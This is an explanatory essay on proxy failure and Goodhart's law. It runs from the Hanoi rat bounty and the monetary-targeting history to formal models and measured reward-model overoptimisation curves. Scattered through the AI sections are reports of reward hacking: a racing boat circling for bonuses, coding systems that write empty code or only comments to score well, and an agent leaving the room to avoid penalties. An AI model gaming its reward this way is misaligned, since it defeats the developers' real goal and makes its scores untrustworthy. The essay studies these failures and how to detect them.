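# Proxy failure under optimisation: how a measure such as GDP parts from its goal, and how to detect it from outcomes

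## What is proxy failure, and what would count as observing it?

Proxy failure occurs when pressure to raise a measure weakens or reverses its link to a goal. Schools use test scores to measure learning, armies have used body counts to measure progress in a war, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year, to measure prosperity. In each case, people want the goal (G) but reward the proxy (M) because they can count M and not G. This often works. When it fails, M can keep rising while G stalls or falls, and anyone who watches only M will mistake the failure for success.

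### The rat tails of Hanoi

In the spring of 1902, the French colonial government of Hanoi had rats in its new sewers and feared an outbreak of bubonic plague, which researchers had recently found was spread by rat fleas. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed what followed from colonial archives and summarised it for Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Sewer workers refused to hunt the rats underground and went on strike. The city offered a few cents for every rat tail brought to the police station, and tails arrived in enormous numbers. After three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing the animals to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from across Tonkin, the surrounding region. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) adds that officials had at first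 paid for whole corpses and switched to tails when the heaps became a nuisance. When the bounty ended, people released their now worthless rats in the city, and the rat population surged.

Here G was a smaller rat population and M was the number of tails. The residents were the optimiser, which is whatever selects for high values of the proxy, whether a person, an institution or a training program. Optimisation pressure is how hard the optimiser selects. A higher bounty would have increased it, and opening the bounty to the whole city did increase it, because many more people were then looking for the easiest way to produce a tail.

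The government had good reason to pay for tails. As John and colleagues point out, nobody could run a continuous census of the rats in a sewer, and even a perfect census would not have shown which resident deserved the money. The government ultimately wanted less plague, so the rat population was itself a proxy, and Vann says that the authorities eventually found quarantine and the burning of belongings more effective. Any claim that a proxy has failed therefore depends on which outcome we choose to count as G.

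(A more famous story, in which the people of Delhi bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty, gave economists the phrase "cobra effect". The columnist behind The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) had seen nothing to suggest that it ever happened. The Hanoi story has an archive behind it.)

### How a remark about money became a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so each bank picked a monetary aggregate to control, a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits. It chose the aggregate that had shown the most stable relation to incomes and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and general turbulence of 1973–74 would account for some of the breakdown, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that it looked worst for the aggregates that the banks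 had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short account of the episode, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The remark is persuasive because it compares the targeted aggregates with ones that nobody targeted, which the oil shock also hit. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because a central bank that picks the series with the best record is partly selecting for luck, and should expect the fit to worsen afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target. Goodhart adds, importantly for detection, that authorities want to show that they met the targets they set, and may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating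 the result.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view of social statistics at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented in 1974, he proposed "pessimistic laws" under which the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Chicago, for example, people trusted the census but were suspicious of the voting figures, even though the vote had much more elaborate safeguards. Votes decided jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made no use of the census in their decisions until shortly before he wrote. Campbell thought the public was right, though he admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

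The wording most people now quote came two decades later, from the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'*, a comment on the spread of audit in British universities. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, since it applies to every measure that becomes a target, while Goodhart described a tendency. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes how broadly people now interpret the original and separates several mechanisms that share the name.

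John and colleagues, who proposed the term "proxy failure", instead look for a single mechanism behind all the cases. Their cases include monetary policy, school tests, drug addiction, where dopamine signals in the brain stand in for value, and the peacock's tail, which peahens take as a sign of a good mate. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the reward depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do nothing for the goal. Agents then drift towards whatever raises the proxy with the fewest resources, and actions that raise only the proxy often seem to need fewer resources than actions that also serve the goal.

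Optimisation pressure does not always make a proxy fail, although Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions. Some proxies stay informative even as they inflate, and an animal signal that cannot be faked remains reliable. A regulator that itself faces competition has a reason to repair its measures, and John and colleagues expect the worst and most persistent failures in institutions that face little competition. They also propose that failure becomes more likely as systems become more complex, but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

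Proxy failure also doesn't require bad intentions, as AI shows most plainly. To train an AI system on a reward, developers have it attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the system's internal numbers to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is M, the task done as the developers meant it is G, and the repeated adjustment supplies the optimisation pressure. Engineers call proxy failure in this setting reward hacking. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) describes a robot trained to move quickly that learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered the distance faster than walking. A simulated racing boat learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never completed the course.

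### Four situations that people run together

People say that a metric has failed in four rather different situations, and the evidence that would reveal each one is different too.

Some measures track their goals poorly even before anyone is rewarded for improving them. Campbell notes that for many crimes, a change in the recorded rate reflects a change in police activity more than a change in the number of criminal acts. That would hold even if no officer's career depended on the figure. The count of dead rats was also a weak guide to the number of live ones from the start, since a big catch can mean either that the hunters are reducing the population or that there are many rats to catch. Pressure didn't create these defects, so they aren't proxy failure. We can distinguish the two by checking how well M tracked G before anyone attached a reward to M. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*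 (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the contrasting case, in which a statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data and people later manipulate its inputs at some cost to themselves. Such a rule can predict well on all the data collected before it went into use.

Falsification is misreporting the proxy. Where officials judged police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, some departments failed to record complaints or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. An independent record of complaints would have exposed the missing ones, but there was none. Campbell also reports the researcher Jerome Skolnick's finding that burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to additional unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The Hanoi tails are a borderline case because the city's count may have been accurate,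 and the deception was about what a tail was supposed to prove.

Falsification is one form of gaming, which means raising the proxy by means that don't serve the goal, but much gaming involves no false report. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and the pupils really did get the scores reported. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice. The contractors argued that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal, so whether a practice counts as gaming depends on who defines G.

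People often do honest work but move their effort from tasks that aren't measured to tasks that are. When an employment office rated its staff by cases handled, they gave quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by placements, they concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet factories with targets by weight made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, and factories with targets by number made whatever was easiest to make, such as the smallest nails. An auditor who checks the count will find nothing wrong, because the interviews and nails were real and the loss is in the work that nobody counted.

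Chasing a proxy can also damage the goal directly. John and colleagues note that it usually just diverts resources from the goal, but in Hanoi every rat that a resident bred made the city's problem worse. Campbell gives a far grimmer example from the Vietnam War. The American military introduced the "body count", a count of enemy dead left on the battlefield, to replace inflated estimates with a more conservative and verifiable figure. Commanders then began to judge individual units by it, and having bodies to count became an objective in itself. Campbell saw the massacre at My Lai as a product of that pressure. The harm occurred even though the body count was arguably a better measure than the earlier estimates.

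### Divergence and pursuit

Someone who reports a proxy failure is usually making two claims. The first, divergence, is that the measure M no longer tracks the goal G, which is a claim about outcomes. The second, pursuit, is that the system is pursuing M and would do so even where M does nothing for G. This is a claim about the system itself, either about people's aims or about whatever inside an AI system produces its behaviour. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other.

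Nobody can establish from the proxy alone that it has diverged from its goal, as the Hanoi archive shows. Vann's research began with a file of about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in two districts between April and July 1902. Reported kills rose from a few hundred a day to commonly between 7,000 and 14,000, peaked above 20,000, then dwindled to a few dozen and finally to none. Nothing in the file explained the pattern, which was equally consistent with a city running out of rats, a strike, or an office that had stopped paying. Vann needed further archives and years of work to piece the story together.

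Live rats without tails, which were outside the count, gave the scheme away at the time. They served as an independent measure, meaning an indicator of the goal, or of what the proxy is supposed to record, that the optimiser gains nothing by changing and cannot easily change. The measure was crude because sightings of tailless rats proved that a tail no longer meant a dead rat, but didn't show whether the rat population was growing or shrinking. For that, officials would have needed estimates of the number of live rats before and after the bounty.

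A proxy can diverge from its goal even when nobody is pursuing the proxy itself. If every hunter in Hanoi had wanted to protect public health and had killed each rat before taking its tail, the tails could still have piled up while the rat population held steady, because rats breed quickly and more seem to have been arriving on ships and trains from China. Something like this may have happened in the earlier phase, when the city was still paying for corpses. John and colleagues report that deliveries grew exponentially while the underground population seemed unaffected.

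Suppose a hunter cares only about the coin. As long as trapping sewer rats is the cheapest way to get tails, this hunter traps sewer rats, and G improves along with M. An inspector comparing tails with live rats would find no divergence. Yet the hunter is pursuing M as single-mindedly as any rat farmer, and will start breeding rats once breeding becomes cheaper. Pursuit matters as a separate question mainly because an aim that produces good outcomes under present conditions can produce bad ones when conditions change.

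Open rat farming is strong evidence that the farmers weren't working for fewer rats, but it doesn't settle what they wanted instead. Money is the most obvious motive, but a resident who mainly wanted to make fools of the French would have cut off tails in the same way. Vann described the affair to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* as "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". Similarly, the racing boat clearly diverges from its intended goal, since it never completes the course, but its circling fits several explanations. The system might seek a high score, seek the bonuses for their own sake, or merely have acquired a habit of turning because turning scored well in training. To tell these apart, an observer needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, for instance one where the bonuses stay on the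 course but no longer earn points. In Hanoi, the equivalent would have been to stop paying for tails and see who went on cutting them off.

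## Why does pushing on a proxy pull it away from the goal?

People sometimes game a measure, as the rat farmers in Hanoi did, but an employer who hires the applicants with the best test scores will tend to overestimate them even if none of them cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine an authority that can't observe the goal G, so it accepts only options whose measure M is above a cut-off. This selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure happens when the authority also changes something in the system, and an adversarial failure happens when somebody else with different aims exploits the measure. Real cases often combine several mechanisms, but each produces a different pattern in the data.

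### Regressional failure: selecting for error

Anyone who selects for a high score on a proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. For example, the applicant with the top test score is probably able, but probably also had a good day.

In the simplest case, the measure M is the goal G plus a measurement error e, where G and e are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because G and e have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the expected value of G given M = m is m/2. Applicants who score 2 have an average G of 1, a gap of 1 between measure and goal. Applicants who score 4 have an average G of 2, a gap of 2. The gap has doubled, but the employer is still better off with the applicants who scored 4. A widening gap between M and G therefore doesn't by itself show that pursuing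 M has done harm.

Error does cost the employer something. About one applicant in 430 scores 4 or more, and an equally rare value of G would be 2.8, so an employer who could see G directly would do better. That is a missed improvement, though, and nothing has got worse. With noisier tests the employer misses more: if the error had variance 3, the expected G would be only m/4. (Errors that produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does can make G stop rising or even fall, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains.)

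The employer can detect regressional failure by testing the same people again. Those who scored 4 will average 2 the second time, whether or not they knew what the first test was for. Correlations are a less reliable guide. In this example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all applicants but only about 0.37 among those who scored above 2, even though the m/2 rule still holds for them. An analyst who looked only at the people hired might conclude that the test had stopped working.

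The same effect occurs on AI leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test in which researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. If a developer submits many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will therefore partly reflect luck.

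*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier post by Garrabrant, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the test was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse at the top of the range. I think the objection is right about the normal case. In practice, it means an investigator should work out how much of a gap selection alone would produce before attributing the rest to pressure.

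### Extremal failure: leaving the familiar range

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches values of M at which the old relation between M and G no longer holds. A shopper may learn from bottles costing $10 to $30 that more expensive wine tastes better. The rule may be right in that range, but a $1,000 bottle may still disappoint, because its price may depend mostly on rarity and on what collectors will pay.

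A proxy can diverge from its goal when the formula linking them is too simple and was fitted to limited data. Suppose the true relation between the measure M and the goal G is G = M − M²/20. A straight line fits well for values of M between 0 and 2, and at M = 2, G is 1.8. But G peaks at 5 when M reaches 10, and falls back to zero by M = 20. Alternatively, the process that links M and G may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows, so the worst storms do more damage than the readings suggest.

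In the data, the old relation between M and G holds at ordinary values of M but changes or breaks down at high ones. An analyst needs independent measurements of G at those high values to detect this. These measurements are often missing because the system had rarely or never reached such values when the authority chose its proxy.

### Causal failure: moving the measure by another route

In a causal failure, an intervention raises the measure M by some means other than improving the goal G. For example, a dean can learn something about teaching from attendance, because good lectures draw students. If the dean makes attendance compulsory, the halls fill whatever the lectures are like. Attendance would still be informative if the dean only used it to choose lecturers and left students free to stay away.

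The authority may set M directly, as when a teacher alters grades, or it may act on a step between G and M or on a cause that they share. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, this changes one of the traits behind both scores, so a score on one test probably predicts the other less well. The pupils aren't necessarily worse off, but further efforts to raise the scores may achieve less than the first ones did.

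A proxy can also fail when the planner starts with an accurate model. A planner who predicts wind speeds correctly can make those predictions wrong by building so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind.

A causal failure can be detected from its timing. M jumps when the authority intervenes, but an independent measure of G doesn't rise with it, while M and G still move together wherever nobody intervened. If the dean's rule covered only the law faculty, attendance in the history faculty should still be higher where teaching is better.

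### Adversarial failure: someone else exploits the measure

Here a second party knows how the authority uses M and has different aims. Sometimes the authority pays people to raise M, as in Hanoi, and they find a cause of M that it had overlooked or assumed to be fixed. Sometimes it offers no reward, but people prepare for the way it chooses. If a builder knows that a customer always accepts the lowest quote, he can quote low and charge heavily for extras. The customer then ends up choosing the builders who are best at hiding costs.

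Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how the American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch managers to sell more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The sales figures rose, but the accounts had no real activity and brought in only about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million. The lecture also describes cheating in Atlanta's public schools, where test scores showed extraordinary gains and losses within a single year. Investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test.

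Distortions of this sort differ from ordinary measurement error in three ways. They begin when people learn about the measure, they should be largest among those who gain most from a high M, and they should move elsewhere when the authority changes what it measures.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad. It proposes, for instance, separating rewards that are highest for the wrong outcome from rewards that are highest for the right outcome but mislead along the way. The second kind misled a simulated agent that was learning to cross a room. It learned to walk out of bounds at once, because ending the attempt with a score of zero was better than continuing and risking penalties. Manheim replied that every failure involving several parties is also one of the single-party failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. On that view,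 "adversarial" describes who is optimising the measure but not how the measure fails. Rat farming, for example, was a causal failure, because breeding rats produced tails without removing any rats from the sewers.

### What the measure leaves out

Many proxies measure one part of the goal accurately and leave out the rest. For example, suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the value of the work is the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer pays for only one of the tasks, the worker spends all ten hours on it, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0, even though the employer counts the hours accurately.

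Mild pressure might have helped a worker who began with two hours on the paid task, producing 2 × 8 = 16, because moving towards five hours raises both the measure and the value. Beyond five, each extra hour lowers the value by more than the one before, with the sixth lowering it by 1 and the tenth by 9. The harm also depends on the value being the product of the hours. If it were the sum, every split would give 10, and paying for one task would do no harm.

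In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how strongly an employer should reward the part of a job it can measure. In their model, effort benefits the employer but is unpleasant for the worker, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of it, x. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where β is fixed and α is the strength of the incentive. A higher α draws out more effort but also makes pay depend more on luck, which a cautious worker dislikes. With a single task, the best α balances these two effects.

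A second task changes the calculation. Take a teacher whose work on basic skills shows up in test scores, and whose work on pupils' reasoning shows up in no measure at all. As long as the teacher is willing to teach some reasoning without extra pay, the best incentive on test scores is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for reasoning. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the teacher's marginal cost of effort rises in each task, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. In the denominator, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the test scores. The new effect is in the numerator, which subtracts the value of the reasoning lessons that the bonus would crowd out from the value of better basic skills.

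Suppose the tests are perfectly accurate, so that σ² is zero, and set B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ to 1. The formula shrinks to α = 1 − C₁₂. If the two kinds of teaching don't compete, the bonus should equal the full value of basic skills. If C₁₂ is 0.5, it should be half that, and as C₁₂ approaches 1 it should almost vanish. So the school may do best with a weak incentive even on something it measures without error. (If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning, C₁₂ would be negative and the school should pay more.)

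Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that even a small bonus can be worse than none. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring, so with any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time and the homeowner gets nothing of value. A flat wage, with instructions on how to divide the time, is better than any such bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

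This proof holds only if the builder will do some work for flat pay. In the hours example, a worker who put in only four hours on a flat wage, split evenly as asked, would produce 2 × 2 = 4, which is still more than 0. A worker who does nothing without a bonus would produce nothing under either arrangement. The sudden switch of all effort also depends on the assumption that hours on the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable. When they are less interchangeable, the teacher formula usually gives a weaker incentive rather than none.

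Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which could sell through their own employees or through independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. But this pattern in firms' choices doesn't show how either kind of sales force would have done under the other arrangement.

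Weak incentives can also work better than strong ones when the worker is able to fake results. In a version from Holmström's lecture, the measure is the sum of real work and manipulation, x = e₁ + e₂, but only e₁ has any value. Suppose each kind of effort costs the worker half its square. A worker paid α per unit of x will set both e₁ and e₂ equal to α. The value of the real work minus the total cost of effort is then α − α², which is a quarter when α is one half but zero when α is 1, because the real work and the faking together then cost as much as the real work is worth.

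*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The robot keeps raising its objective as far as these limits allow. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the objective.

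That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to guarantee serious loss. First, roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Then, for any given level of welfare, a low enough floor ensures that the robot eventually pushes welfare below that level, whichever incomplete objective its designers chose.

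Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's own run, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. It ends below where it started whichever two attributes the objective includes.

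These results concern a robot that pursues one fixed objective to its limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion for sufficiently capable agents, unless their designers can specify the objective in an astronomical amount of detail. But it also includes a theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", that an agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs even with a crude objective.

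Some AI coding systems have omitted the code itself. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a system that was rewarded for code quality alone and produced empty code or only comments, which got the highest quality scores. In another project in the review, models learned to write no code at all, because that always counted as secure. Like the worker who spends all ten hours on one task, these systems did perfectly on the part that was rewarded and neglected the rest.

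But an omission doesn't by itself show that pressure has done any harm. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to judge whether AI systems have fixed real software problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of such software to review 296 AI-written changes. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the software, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The reviewers were also inconsistent, accepting only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and METR used that figure as its baseline. The tests clearly leave out things that maintainers want, such as code quality. But the gap between passing the tests and being accepted might have been just as wide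 before anyone trained a model to pass tests like these.

### When pushing on a proxy does no harm

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still ranks people correctly by weight. So does any proxy M that differs from the goal G only by a constant, M = G + c, when it ranks outcomes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such a score ranks an AI system's outputs just as the goal would. Picking the highest-scoring output from more and more candidates therefore can't systematically lower G. Wahi therefore distinguishes a gap between M and G from a fall in G while M rises. The gap can even grow without harm. If M = 3G, every improvement in G widens the gap, but M still ranks the outputs correctly.

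A proxy that rises with the goal along a curve is less safe than one that rises in a straight line, because it reliably ranks guaranteed outcomes but not gambles. Suppose the proxy M equals G², where G measures the goal and is never negative. A guaranteed G of 5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. But the guaranteed outcome scores 25 on the proxy and the gamble averages 40.5, so an optimiser that maximises the average of M will choose the gamble.

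In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the goal. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and bedroom only, switching from one fixed cleaning plan to another can never raise the reward while leaving fewer rooms clean. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, the robot earns more reward by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

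Even the two-room reward fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the goal. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 on the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised behaviour is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours as the goal does, or if the proxy or the goal gives every behaviour the same score. With a finite list of behaviours, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the goal, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

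Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if there is even one possible case in which it rises while the goal falls, including cases the optimiser would never encounter. They acknowledge that this definition is conservative. Many hackable proxies may be safe enough under limited optimisation pressure.

Omitted attributes can be harmless too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and its objective weights the others as people do, then each gain in M is an equal gain in G. Even if the robot can change the omitted attributes, a proxy can still be safe for small steps, provided it covers the attributes whose improvement currently adds the most value for the resources used and the robot wastes nothing. In the hours example, a bonus for the first task does only good as long as the worker spends less than five hours on it.

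## How much pressure does it take, and does the goal stall or fall?

As an authority demands higher and higher scores on the measure M, the options it accepts can keep getting better on the goal G, level off, or get worse. Which of these happens depends a lot on how often M greatly overstates G. A very high score still indicates a good option if huge errors are rare enough, but otherwise it mostly indicates a huge error.

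### The tail of the error

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. When ξ is positive, the measure overstates how good an option is. For most of their results, they assume ξ is independent of G.

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. An error ten times the usual size practically never happens in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but happens occasionally in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

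Suppose G is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so that choosing at random gives an average of 0.5. Compare three kinds of error:

- Normal errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1.
- Exponential errors are always positive and average 0.1. Each further step in size makes them rarer by the same factor.
- Power-law errors are also positive and average 0.1, but doubling the size makes them only eight times rarer.

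The table gives the average G among the accepted options.

| Lowest M accepted | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

To score 10, an option with G = 1 needs an error of 9, and an option with G = 0 needs an error of 10. With power-law errors, the smaller error is only about 1.4 times as likely, so good options have little advantage. Their advantage grows with the cut-off if errors are normal, but stays the same if errors are exponential, so extra pressure then has no effect.

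Before any selection, the power-law measure looks like the best of the three, because its correlation with G across all options is 0.98, against 0.94 for the others. It also works well under moderate pressure. G peaks at about 0.95 when the authority accepts the top 5% of options, and falls to 0.67 when it accepts only one in 9,000.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, which is to select at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. This minimum is 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their limit is about one option in 50 billion. The heavy-tailed rule can be too cautious, as in the example above, where it gives 20%, four times the share at which G peaks.

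### Absent, benign, weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these cases by the correlation between M and G among the selected options. In their weak case, as with the exponential errors, the correlation approaches zero and more pressure is useless. In their strong case, as with the power-law errors, it turns negative and more pressure is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* applies the same distinction to training general-purpose AI, where the options are the possible trained models.

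Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that G and ξ are independent, and also look at where G ends up. (They print the equation once as G = M + ξ, but their results use M = G + ξ.) Write E(G | M > m) for the average G among options that score above m. As m rises towards its highest possible value, they distinguish four cases:

- **Absent:** the correlation between G and M among the selected options stays positive, and E(G | M > m) approaches the highest possible G. The measure keeps working.
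- **Benign:** the correlation approaches zero, but E(G | M > m) still approaches the highest possible G. The measure no longer separates the best options from each other, but all of them are good.
- **Weak:** E(G | M > m) stays below some level that is itself below the highest possible G. Pressure can't deliver the best outcomes.
- **Strong:** E(G | M > m) approaches the lowest possible G. Pressure ends in the worst outcomes.

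The two papers therefore use "strong" differently. In the power-law example, G falls towards 0.5, its average without selection, rather than 0. This fall counts as strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

Dependence between G and ξ matters little when the two are jointly normal. For a high cut-off m, the average G is then roughly m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M), where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. So if M and G are positively correlated to begin with, the average G keeps rising as m increases, and the effect is benign.

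With heavy-tailed errors, the outcome can be much worse if the error and G are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where G is small, and pressure drives G to zero, its minimum. In this construction, G falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an error of a given size is then rarer and only options with a very low G are likely to produce it. A tenfold higher cut-off eventually divides the average G by 100 if the chance of an error above x shrinks as 1/x², and by 1,000 if it shrinks as 1/x³.

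El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which G falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, but their tails are heavier where G is lower. An auditor who checked only the average error and its spread at each level would find nothing wrong.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes will drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown them. The designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with the true goal, G, across a wide range of algorithms. Yet of 100,000 candidates, the one that scores best on the measure achieves a G of 986, while the highest G among the candidates is 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows how an algorithm that changes its own users can produce extreme errors.

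### Measured curves in language models

Researchers have measured such curves by training language models on reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. G here is what people really prefer, which is expensive to measure at every level of pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model's score as G.

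The experiments applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to earn higher proxy scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, measured how far each method had moved the model from its original behaviour. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it grows slowly with n.

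With d as the square root of this divergence, the following curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and return to its starting value at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

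Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent normal noise, as in the hiring example, wouldn't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed noise could also cause a fall, and the curves alone don't rule it out. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

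A gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so this design can't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this problem by using GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy under standard best-of-n sampling also rises and then falls there as n grows.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, which increases by only 40% over the whole range. (The plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, with an R²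 of 0.990 against 0.992.)

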